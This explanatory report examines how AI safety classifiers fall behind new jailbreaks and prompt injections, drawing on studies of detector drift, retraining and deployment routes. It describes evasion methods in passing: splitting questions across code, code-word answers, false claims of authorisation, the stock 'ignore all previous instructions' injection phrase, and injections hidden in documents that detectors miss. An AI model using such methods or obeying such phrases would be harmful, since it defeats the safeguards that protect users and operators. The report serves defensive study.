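# How Deployed Safety Classifiers Go Stale and How They Are Kept Current

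## What is a guardrail, and what does it mean for one to go stale?

A guardrail is a safety classifier that runs separately from an application's main language model. It labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless so that the application can block the harmful ones. For example, a bank's customer-service chatbot might pass every incoming message through a guardrail before the main model reads it. Many guardrails are themselves language models, much smaller than the main one, and are trained on labelled examples that the developer gathered before release. Attackers keep inventing new attacks after release, and a guardrail is stale when it misses attacks that a newer version, or one retrained on current data, would catch.

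Language models already get safety training, so adding a second layer needs some justification. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail in production at the Chinese security company Sangfor and gives two reasons for having one. Safety training is stored in the main model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes it expensive to change, and an attacker who gets past it faces no further defence. A guardrail adds that defence, and it can be cheap because it can be small. Sangfor's has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models it typically protects. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, which Microsoft offers to its cloud customers, is smaller still. According to Microsoft's catalogue entry, developers can retrain it without specialised hardware.

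How quickly a guardrail can be retrained matters more for staleness than how much it costs to run. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a frontier model takes so long that its safety training is often months or more behind the latest attacks, whereas an operator can update a separate classifier much more often. They compare such classifiers to antivirus software. On this view, an operator who never updates a guardrail loses much of the benefit of keeping it separate from the model.

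### Before the model, after it, or over the whole exchange

The simplest arrangement puts the guardrail in front of the main model. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes a set-up in which an allowed prompt goes on to the main model, while a blocked one gets a fixed safe reply without the main model running. A guardrail can also sit behind the main model and check its answer. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of guardrails for both positions, including a variant that checks an answer piece by piece as the main model writes it, so the application can cut off a harmful answer partway.

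A guardrail's position affects which new attacks get through. A newly disguised prompt may fool a guardrail that reads only prompts, but one that reads answers can still catch the result if the answer is in plain language. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an Anthropic system with one classifier on the input and another on the output, and found two ways around it. Some attackers scattered a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces of computer code and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in riddles or code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, which look innocent to a classifier that never saw the question.

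Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000, about half as many per query. Two is a small count, and the two systems guarded different Claude models, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The mechanism is still convincing, because a disguised answer is much easier to recognise alongside the prompt that explains the disguise. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute, but Cunningham and colleagues later more than offset the increase by having a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute.

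### What the attacks are

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. Typical methods include asking the model to play a character without rules, encoding the request in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), or translating it into a language that the safety training barely covered. Piet and colleagues split a jailbreak into an exploit, which is the reusable wording that gets past the safety training, and a payload, which is the harmful request. One exploit can work with many payloads, which is why people share exploits online.

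In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, divert it from what its user asked for. The attacker is usually someone other than the user. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it to the flaw behind decades of attacks on databases. NIST uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any untrusted text that overrides a developer's instructions, and calls the hidden-content kind *indirect* prompt injection. From here on, this report uses "prompt injection" to mean only the indirect kind.

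Not every guardrail covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on a large corpus of attacks to detect both. OpenAI's moderation service has categories for harms such as violence, harassment and self-harm, but none for jailbreaks as such.

### Why false positives must be rare

A guardrail typically gives each input a score, and the application blocks the input if the score is above a threshold. Two error rates describe how well this works. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, while the true positive rate is the share it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless inputs.

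Error rates that look respectable on a benchmark can be far too high in practice. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark covering 18 guardrails, singles out PolyGuard-8B for doing well on both types of error, with a false negative rate of 9.58% and a false positive rate of 9.11% when classifying prompts. Suppose an application receives 100,000 prompts a day and 100 of them are attacks (an invented figure, though most traffic is surely harmless). The guardrail would stop about 90 attacks, but it would also block about 9,100 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, or about 100 for every attack it stops. Even if the false positive rate were 0.1% and the false negative rate stayed the same, it would block about 100 harmless prompts a day, and more than half of all blocks would be mistakes.

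The general formula gives precision, the share of blocks that are correct. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines detectors that look for signs of prompt injection in the record of an AI agent's actions. One detector scored 0.879 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With attacks in 2% of sessions, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Most published tests would not reveal this, because attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples in the eleven evaluations the paper audited. Precision also varied by a factor of three depending on how many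 of the harmless sessions were tricky. For the same reason, the real ratio in the PolyGuard example could be lower than a hundred to one, since ordinary traffic may contain fewer borderline prompts than a benchmark does.

Operators who run guardrails on real traffic aim far lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The 0.38% of an earlier version had been high enough to limit where Anthropic could use it. (These figures count correct blocks too, so the false positive rate can hardly be higher than they are.)

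When a new attack appears, an operator usually has to change the guardrail itself. Lowering the threshold until the guardrail catches the attack would also block more of the harmless traffic, and operators can tolerate very few additional wrong blocks.

### How a guardrail reaches an application

Whether a changed guardrail ever protects a given application depends on how the application gets it. There are five common routes:

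- The application calls a hosted service, and the supplier changes the guardrail behind it. OpenAI says that it plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously, and warns that rules built on the model's scores may need recalibration. The developer gets new versions without doing anything, but a threshold chosen for the old version may no longer fit.
- The application calls a numbered version of a hosted service. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page offers a moving name, "latest", alongside a dated snapshot whose behaviour stays fixed. Choosing the snapshot is an example of pinning: fixing an application to one exact version, so that it does not pick up later ones automatically. The only dated snapshot on the page is from September 2024, so "latest" is no guarantee of a recent model.
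- The developer downloads the weights and runs the guardrail on the company's own machines. Qwen3Guard comes this way, in three sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and so does Prompt Guard 2. The copy stays as it is until someone replaces it. Meta also recommends further training on the application's own data, which improves results but leaves the developer with a private variant that has to go through that training again whenever Meta releases a new version.
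- The developer installs a software library that fetches the weights. The code names a guardrail, and the library downloads it from a public repository and often keeps a copy on disk. The version that runs then depends on the library's own release, on the exact name in the code and on whatever copy is already there.
- The guardrail comes with a device. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* explain that the language model built into iPhones and Macs changes when a person updates the operating system. The February 2026 entry lists improved guardrails along with a new model (the improvement was fewer wrong blocks, with no mention of new attacks). In Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions*, the company advises developers to make sure that their apps work for people on all model versions, which amounts to saying that old and new copies run side by side.

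The supplier of a hosted guardrail can update it with one decision for every customer who has not pinned a version, but updating a guardrail on phones depends on separate decisions by millions of people who have probably never heard of guardrails. Many applications stay on old versions, pinned or otherwise, for reasons that are a separate topic.

### Drift and staleness

Drift is change over time in the inputs a classifier receives, compared with those it was trained on. Piet and colleagues formalize this using a prompt $x$ and its correct label $y$, which is either harmless or malicious. They allow $p(x)$, how often each kind of prompt arrives, and $p(y)$, the share of prompts that are attacks, to change over time. They hold $p(y \mid x)$ fixed, so a prompt that counts as an attack in February still counts as one in December. Under this assumption, old training examples stay correctly labeled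 but cover less and less of what comes in.

The assumption suits jailbreaks well but changes in rules less well, because a legislature or a company can decide that content it used to permit is now harmful, which changes the correct label for the same prompt. Ming and colleagues mention newly regulated content as one source of gaps in their guardrail.

Drift is a change in the traffic, such as new topics from users or new wordings from attackers, and it doesn't always make a guardrail stale. A well-built guardrail may miss no more than it did before. A guardrail can also fail badly without being stale, if a freshly retrained one would fail on the same attacks. But drift often leads to staleness. A detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of data and then left alone went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% within nine months.

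Ming and colleagues distinguish attacks that are new in form from attacks that are new in content. The first kind presents a familiar harmful request in a new way, such as by rewriting it in classical Chinese, framing it as role-play or disguising it in mathematical symbols. The second kind is worded ordinarily but involves content their guardrail had never learned to treat as harmful, such as requests for help with gambling or misinformation about territorial claims. New forms tend to look odd, which gives a monitoring system something to detect. New harmful content reads like any other message, and Sangfor discovered it mostly through customer complaints.

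The guardrail that Sangfor put into production in March 2026 both missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones. It caught only 43% of the harmful gambling requests. On role-play prompts, it caught 97% of the attacks but also blocked 67% of the harmless prompts written in the same style. The style was unfamiliar to the guardrail, and it blocked most prompts written that way, whether or not they were harmful. A guardrail that has fallen behind can therefore annoy honest users as well as let attackers through, and an operator who watches only for missed attacks would overlook the harmless prompts being blocked.

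### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from an attack's first use until a given application runs a guardrail that stops it. It is the sum of four delays:

$$T_{\text{exposure}} = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{build}} + T_{\text{release}} + T_{\text{install}}$$

Someone has to notice that the guardrail misses the attack. Someone then has to build a fix by collecting and labelling examples, retraining the guardrail and testing it. The supplier has to release the new version after any review it requires, and finally the application has to install it. The first three steps take the same time for all of a supplier's customers, but the last varies by application, so an attack that was blocked long ago for one customer can still be fully effective against another.

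At Sangfor, retraining the guardrail by hand against a new threat took 40 to 90 hours, and a largely automated process cut this to 16 to 24 hours. The backlog was probably the bigger problem. The manual team could handle three or four new threats a month, but 15 appeared in two months, so roughly half of them would have had to wait. Ming and colleagues write that, with the automated process, the pace depends on how quickly new threats surface and clear release review.

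How much a faster fix helps depends on how long the other steps take. In a made-up example, noticing the problem takes a week, release review two days, and installation a month. Cutting the time to build the fix from 65 hours to 20 then shortens the window from about 42 days to about 40. For an application on a hosted service, where installation takes no time, the same improvement shortens the window from just under 12 days to just under 10. Both save about two days, but that is about a sixth of the hosted application's window and less than a twentieth of the other's.

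The delays raise different practical questions. For noticing, the question is how an operator can tell that a guardrail has gone stale. For building, it is how quickly a guardrail can learn a new attack without forgetting old ones. For releasing, it is how to ship an update without breaking the applications that depend on it. For installing, the questions are why applications keep running old guardrails, who is responsible for updating them, and whether a supplier can make an outdated copy stop running. The harm done by a long window depends on how fast guardrails fall behind and how much of their failure is due to age.

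The calculation assumes that the attack stays the same until the fix is deployed, which favors the defender. An adaptive attacker tests against the guardrail in use and changes the attack until it gets through, so a new version can start to go stale on the day it is deployed.

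## How quickly do guardrails fall behind new attacks?

The best available measurement suggests that guardrails fall behind slowly. In their JailbreaksOverTime study, Piet and colleagues trained a detector once and then froze it. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, a little over half a percentage point a month. But they had to reconstruct many of the attack dates, and nobody in their data was trying to beat the detector. No other published study appears to have followed a guardrail through months of dated attacks.

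### Dating the jailbreaks

Testing a detector on a model supplier's real traffic would measure the decline most accurately, but privacy restrictions ruled that out. Piet and colleagues instead assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from late February to late December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of dated chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated prompts from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. The researchers discarded about two thirds of JailbreakHub's 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks because they were single-purpose role-play, harmless or otherwise unusable.

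The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated. JailbreakChat was a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked, and the Internet Archive holds 188 snapshots of its vote counts from 2023. Piet and colleagues extracted 76 reusable exploits from these snapshots. They dated each exploit to the day it received the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and ignored its earlier votes. They estimated the counts for days without a snapshot by linear interpolation. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks and gave each one a different harmful request as its payload.

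The draws imitate two kinds of attacker, in equal numbers on average. A novice uses whatever is well known, and so picks exploit $i$ in proportion to its net votes $v_i$. An experienced attacker follows trends, and picks in proportion to how fast the votes are rising. The chance of drawing exploit $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j \phi_j}, \qquad \phi_i = \begin{cases} \max(v_i,\, 0) & \text{for a novice} \\ \max(dv_i/dt,\, 0) & \text{for an experienced attacker} \end{cases}$$

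Most of the dataset tracks which exploits were popular at a given time, which is not quite the same as what people were sending to chatbots.

### Nine months without an update

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the detector. With the threshold set to allow 0.1% false positives, the version trained only on data from the first month still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the last month.

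The counts behind these percentages are small. The dataset has roughly 360 jailbreaks in each 28-day window that Piet and colleagues used to average error rates, so the detector went from missing about one per window to missing about 20. Many of those prompts share an exploit and differ only in the payload, so the 20 misses could come from two or three exploits that the detector hardly ever recognises. If so, the average is misleading, because an attacker needs only one exploit that works reliably. The rate of decline is also uncertain. When Piet and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds, the share of jailbreaks that the frozen detector caught over the whole period varied by about two percentage points either way, which is large compared with a decline of about five points.

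Meta's original Prompt Guard did worse on the same data, even though it was released in 2024, after every attack in the dataset. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 86.9% of the attacks, while the detector trained on a single month of 2023 data caught 98.0%. That detector was trained on the same kind of data as the test, which evidently mattered more than Prompt Guard's later release date.

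### How much retraining recovers

Weekly retraining removed nearly all of the decline. Over the whole period, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the frozen detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and the retrained one caught 99.7%.

The retraining also needed no new human labels. Piet and colleagues compared weekly retraining on correct labels with self-labelling, in which the current detector labels the week's prompts and the next detector trains on those labels. Both reached 99.7%. Self-labelling works because most new jailbreaks reuse parts of old ones. If the detector recognises a new prompt by its familiar parts, the unfamiliar parts enter the training data with the right label, and the next detector can recognise those too.

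The same loop can also spread mistakes. A jailbreak that the detector takes for harmless becomes a training example of a harmless prompt, which teaches the next version to let similar ones through. This is what seems to have happened when Piet and colleagues started from one week of human-labelled data instead of a month. The detector could no longer get down to 0.1% false positives at all. At 0.3%, it caught the following shares of jailbreaks:

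| Retraining interval | Correct labels | Self-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Monthly | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |

With a longer interval, the old detector labels prompts that have drifted further from its training data, so more of its labels are wrong. Once the interval reached two months, self-labelling was no better than leaving the detector unchanged. With the threshold loosened to 1% false positives, it was worse, at 96.3% against 98.0% for the unchanged detector.

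The quality of the starting data seems to matter more than the schedule. A detector that started from a full month of human labels caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the final month whether it retrained on its own labels weekly or monthly. To save computing power, the detector can be retrained only on the half of the data it is least sure about, but those are the prompts it is most likely to mislabel. This lowered the catch rate to 97.8% at 1% false positives, slightly below the rate with no retraining. A smaller model, TinyLlama, caught 99.7% at that false positive rate when retrained with correct labels, but only 94.6% with its own labels.

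These results depend on new attacks resembling old ones. Piet and colleagues also tested the self-labelling detector on jailbreaks from GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods which search for text that gets past a model's safety training. The dataset contains no jailbreaks from either method, and the detector caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. A guardrail can fall behind as soon as a wholly new family of attacks appears, so Piet and colleagues paired self-labelling with a separate monitor that looks for the effects of jailbreaks.

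### Which way the estimate errs

Most of the dataset comes from 76 exploits, and this repetition probably makes the decline look too slow. Exploits that were popular in the first month, which the detector has already learned, keep appearing, especially in the novice draws, because selecting by total votes favours older exploits. Repetition also inflates the retrained detector's score, since after one round of retraining it is tested on the same exploits with only the payload changed. Its 99.7% is likely too high for attackers who reword their prompts.

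The search for jailbreaks in JailbreakHub is biased in the same direction. Piet and colleagues found 223 jailbreaks by looking for stock phrases such as "if you have understood", which favours jailbreaks that resemble one another.

The dating rule, by contrast, makes the frozen detector look more out of date than it would have been in real use. An exploit posted in March that went viral in June counts as new in June, although a real operator could have trained on it in March. The miss rate also overstates the harm, because some jailbreaks don't work. The model used for testing gave no harmful answer to 43% of the jailbreaks that the self-labelling detector missed.

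The assumption that attackers ignore the detector is probably the largest source of error, and it makes the decline look slower than it would be under attack. The exploits of 2023 evolved to get past the safety training of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and nobody was testing them against this detector. An attacker who tested against it could have found a gap in much less than nine months.

It is harder to say how including the missing kinds of attack would change the result. The dataset has no prompt injections, no jailbreaks spread over several messages and none written for a single request. A detector trained on this data would presumably miss many of these attacks from the first day, so those misses would not be a sign that it had gone stale. Whether these attacks change faster than reusable jailbreaks is unknown, and Piet and colleagues say only that they could drift differently.

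So half a point a month is a reasonable guess for a guardrail whose attackers copy jailbreaks from websites, but it is far too optimistic if they study the guardrail itself.

### What attackers actually use

Criminals' own records point to crude methods. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, recovered from computers on which attackers ran AI coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. Most of the time the attacker simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. One fraudster saved the claim in the assistant's long-term memory so that it applied to every later session. Another group divided its campaigns among more than a dozen agents with narrow tasks so that no single request looked like an attack. Some models objected and asked for proof of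 authorisation, and one attacker responded by switching to a model without such restrictions.

None of these methods needs to be newer than the guardrail to work, so attackers who can succeed with them have little reason to invent new ones. A claim to have permission reads much the same in any year, and it is often true, because professional security testers make the same requests.

The logs are limited evidence. The hackers had exposed them online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), so careful attackers are probably underrepresented. Biasini gives no count of how often each method appeared. The post also uses "guardrails" for any protection, including a model's own training to refuse, so we can't determine from it how often a separate classifier failed.

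*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) also reports that, for chatbots in general, real jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, and that this did not change over time. The paper presents this as evidence against an escalating arms race. This is only partly reassuring for guardrails, because a new exploit can be as simple as the last one and still use wording that was not in a guardrail's training data.

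### How long attacks stay in circulation

New jailbreaks take weeks to spread, at least in public. *Do Anything Now* (2023), the study behind JailbreakHub, traced families of related jailbreak prompts and found that they generally began on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. An operator who gathers new jailbreaks only from websites would start about three weeks late and would never see some of them. JailbreakChat was a website, so many of its exploits may have been in use for some time before their first vote.

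How long a jailbreak then stays in use is less clear, but there is better data for injections. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed about 15,400 injections. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common were variations on "ignore all previous instructions". The researchers then searched the Internet Archive for older copies of the affected pages from the crawl. Among pages with an archived copy, 93% already carried an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures suggest that even a guardrail last updated a year earlier could have been trained on most of the injections found on the web.

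This picture is probably too optimistic. Tracing back from pages that still have an injection misses those that were added and removed in between. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded pages in January 2026, three months after the crawl, about a third of the injections in the visible or hidden body of the page seemed to be gone. The search also relied on 3,963 known phrases and their variants, so it couldn't find injections with entirely new wording. The template count partly reflects repetition within single sites. Five of the ten most common templates each appeared on only one or two hosts, and those five made up more than a quarter of all cases.

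Many of these injections were not attacks in the usual sense either. Site owners often used them to deter or identify AI crawlers. Someone who only wants a crawler to print random numbers has little need to keep ahead of guardrails, but someone trying to steal data from an AI agent does. Malicious injections may be becoming more common. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more of them on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025, though this increase doesn't show how quickly their wording changes.

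### Tests from 2026

As of December 2026, there appears to be no time-ordered test like JailbreaksOverTime for injection detectors. Many recent evaluations exist, but they don't show how any one detector's performance changed as attacks evolved.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, comes closest for injections, with fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026. Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate AI agents that use tools, and the third, BIPIA, plants injections in emails, tables and answers about code. Grouping Liu's results by release year gives these medians for the share of injections caught at 1% false positives:

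| Release year | Detectors | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 12% | 21% | 3% |
| 2024 | 4 | 9% | 17% | 9% |
| 2025 | 5 | 61% | 58% | 20% |
| 2026 | 4 | 73% | 93% | 21% |

All fifteen detectors in the table faced the same fixed attacks, so the table does not measure how detectors age. AgentDojo came out in mid-2024, so later developers could have built their detectors with it in mind. Detectors from the same year also differ widely. PIGuard and the larger Prompt Guard 2, both from 2025, caught 2.1% and 69.4% of the AgentDojo injections, respectively. Prismor, from 2026, did worse on τ-bench than either detector from 2023.

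Liu attributes the differences to whether a detector was trained on inputs structured like those in the test. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. Training on these attacks did not help PIGuard detect them in tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing attacks it had not.

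Two other papers also don't measure how quickly guardrails fall behind. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests injections that depend on a trigger. At its default threshold, Prompt Guard 2 caught only 13.6% of the attacks in the paper's test set, but a single score gives no rate of decline. The threshold was also part of the problem, because the guardrail usually rated attacks as more suspicious than harmless inputs (it scored 0.93 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) studies drift, but its jailbreak test inserts prompts from public collections at a fixed point in an artificial stream, without establishing that they are newer than the classifiers' training data.

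The closest thing to a dated test of a guardrail in production comes from Ming and colleagues, who describe a Sangfor guardrail that went live on 30 March 2026. They tested it on six threats that surfaced in its traffic between April and June. Its F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed attacks and wrong blocks, averaged about 58 on those threats and about 85 on six general safety benchmarks. The 27-point gap is a poor measure of how far the guardrail fell behind in three months, because Ming and colleagues chose the threats from the 15 that had caused it trouble, and any guardrail will do badly on a test made up of its own failures. Some of the threats weren't new, either. Attackers were already using role-play in 2023, so the guardrail's inability to tell harmful role-play from harmless was a weakness from the day it went live.

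## How much of a guardrail's failure is due to its age?

Age probably explains only part of what guardrails miss, and nobody seems to have measured how large that part is for a guardrail in production. Three causes can produce the same symptoms in production, where attacks get through or the guardrail blocks too many harmless prompts:

- **Age:** the attacks are newer than the training data.
- **Narrow training:** the training data never covered this kind of input, although examples existed at the time.
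- **Dependence on another model:** the guardrail reads numbers that another model computes, and someone has updated that model.

The remedy depends on the cause of the failure. Retraining on the latest attacks addresses age, but it does little to correct narrow training if the new examples come from the same few sources as the old ones. After a model update, the guardrail may need only a new threshold.

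Testing a guardrail on old inputs helps to identify why it fails. A guardrail that has only aged still catches the attacks it caught at release. One with narrow training would already have missed the kinds of attack it misses now. If the underlying model has changed, the guardrail scores old prompts differently, starting on the day of the update.

### Narrow training, and why ordinary tests hide it

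Many of the relevant studies report AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a guardrail gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless input (ties count as half):

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{attack}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the guardrail's score for input $x$. A perfect guardrail has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC point is 0.01. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a guardrail can have an excellent AUC even if its threshold is badly placed.

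Developers often estimate a classifier's performance by cross-validation. They pool their datasets and shuffle the prompts into, say, five parts. They train on four parts, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. Each test prompt then shares a source with many training prompts, which gives the classifier an advantage. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage by training on all the datasets except one, testing on that one, and repeating this for each dataset.

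*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied both tests to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and ordinary emails. The classifiers were linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out testing. This means the probe ranked an attack below a harmless prompt in about 4 of every 1,000 random pairs under cross-validation, and in about 88 under the stricter test. Across four language models, cross-validation overstated the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

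Part of the explanation may be that a classifier can learn which dataset a prompt came from instead of what makes it an attack. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognises the layout of an Enron email can label every Enron email correctly without having learned anything about attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, which shows that the datasets are easy to tell apart.

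It is less clear how much of the gap comes from such shortcuts. Fomin found 14 apparent shortcuts among the 50 most influential features of one classifier, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for the loss. The gap also appeared in datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts. Seven standard fixes, such as reweighting the examples or removing the activation directions that identify a dataset, did between 1.75 points worse and 0.7 points better than doing nothing. Information about a prompt's source dataset seems to overlap with information about harm, so it is hard to remove one without damaging the other.

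A classifier can lose accuracy on a dataset left out of its training even when that dataset is older than all the training data, so this loss isn't due to age. It can still be large. On one dataset that is half attacks and half harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when it didn't. By comparison, the catch rate of Piet and colleagues' frozen detector fell about five points in nine months. Accuracy and catch rate are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but a change of source seems able to reduce performance more than nine months of new jailbreaks.

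A particular product's gap may differ from Fomin's, though, because a supplier can train on all 18 datasets, and real traffic may be more or less familiar than a held-out dataset. Results for a single dataset also varied widely between models. When the InjecAgent dataset was held out, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of its injections and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

### Public prompts and new ones

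Text guardrails show a similar gap. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B performed best overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless conversations, which most guardrails get right, while all but ten of the new prompts are harmful. Qwen3Guard's estimated accuracy on harmful prompts alone, based on Young's other figures, still falls from about 90% to about a third. But Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point drop in accuracy in the original comparison came almost entirely from the different mix of prompts.

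Sampling error can't explain Qwen3Guard's fall either, since Young puts the margin for 145 prompts at about plus or minus eight points. The choice of prompts is a bigger concern. Young wrote attacks in styles expected to work, and 75 of the 145 present a request as research or corporate business. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one example, a person claims to work for a vendor and asks, "What's the process for accessing your vendor database?" The question is harmful only if the claim is false, which a guardrail cannot check. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but Qwen3Guard's developers may never have intended it to block such a question.

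The public score may also be too high. Many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, well before Qwen3Guard's release, so its developers could have trained on some of the test prompts. Young suspects this but can't prove it. If they did, the 91.0% partly reflects memorization, and the guardrail was never as good at unfamiliar prompts as its score suggested.

The gap, whatever its true size, is weak evidence about the effect of a guardrail's age. The new prompts were new in that nobody had published them. Pretending to be a researcher is an old trick, and someone could have written most of these prompts in 2023.

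### Injection detectors on unfamiliar inputs

Injection detectors also fail on inputs that are different but not newer. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three released detectors so that each blocked 1% of the harmless prompts in a collection of short, standalone prompts, then kept the thresholds fixed while changing the inputs. Some attacks were direct overrides, in which the user types the malicious instruction. Others were injections at the end of an email or a table. Harmful injections added a scam or misinformation, and hijacking injections changed the model's task with an innocent-sounding instruction, such as to translate its answer or replace words with emoji.

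| Result at the fixed threshold | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct overrides missed | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Harmful injections missed | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Hijacking injections missed | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words blocked | 46% | 19% | 13% |

The detectors missed more than half of the direct overrides, even though these came from the same collection as the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. Those misses therefore happened without any shift in the data. Detection also didn't always get worse on a different collection. All three detectors did well on jailbreaks, which resemble the attacks their developers built them to catch. The 22% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 is less impressive than it looks, because at that threshold the detector also blocked 14.5% of the harmless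 documents.

Biswas emphasises that the detectors rated the attacks they missed, on average, at least 99% likely to be harmless. This is mostly a consequence of the thresholds, which lay between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack has to score below the threshold, so the detector must have rated it at least 97% likely to be harmless. The need for such low thresholds is more informative. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave more than half of the direct overrides less than a 0.4% chance of being attacks, so no moderate change of threshold would catch them.

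A controlled test by Biswas helps explain the misses. It scored innocent-sounding hijack instructions alone and inside a document. ProtectAI's average score fell from 0.523 to 0.070 when the instruction was inside a document, even though that placement is what makes it an injection. The added length didn't cause the drop, since the instruction scored 0.600 when surrounded by 600 characters of meaningless padding but 0.007 when surrounded by the same amount of coherent text. The larger Prompt Guard 2 scored these instructions near zero in both positions and reacted mainly to harmful wording. Liu similarly found that most of the attacks in a test were already familiar to PIGuard, but it did no better on them inside tool outputs. A detector with this weakness would miss an ordinary instruction in an ordinary document even when newly deployed.

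*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measures how often detectors block harmless prompts as well as how often they miss attacks. Shire and Kim trained three detectors and tested them alongside four released ones, keeping all rewordings of a prompt together in either the training data or the test data. The benchmark adds separate tests for disguised attacks, unfamiliar subjects and formats, and harmless prompts that discuss security. One detector had an F1 above 98 out of 100 on the ordinary test but blocked about a third of the harmless security-related prompts from outside collections. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rate on everyday traffic would be much lower. Another detector caught nearly all attacks on most subjects but only 43.5% of those involving code.

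Shire and Kim then tried every threshold for the detectors they had trained, and none gave an F1 of at least 95 while blocking at most 10% of the outside security-related prompts. Adding tricky harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated wrong blocks on test prompts written in the same style, but most of the wrong blocks on the outside prompts remained. An operator who retrains this way and tests on similar examples could easily conclude that the problem was solved. The attackers in PIDS-Bench don't adapt and the data is fixed, so age plays no part in these failures.

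### When the underlying model changes

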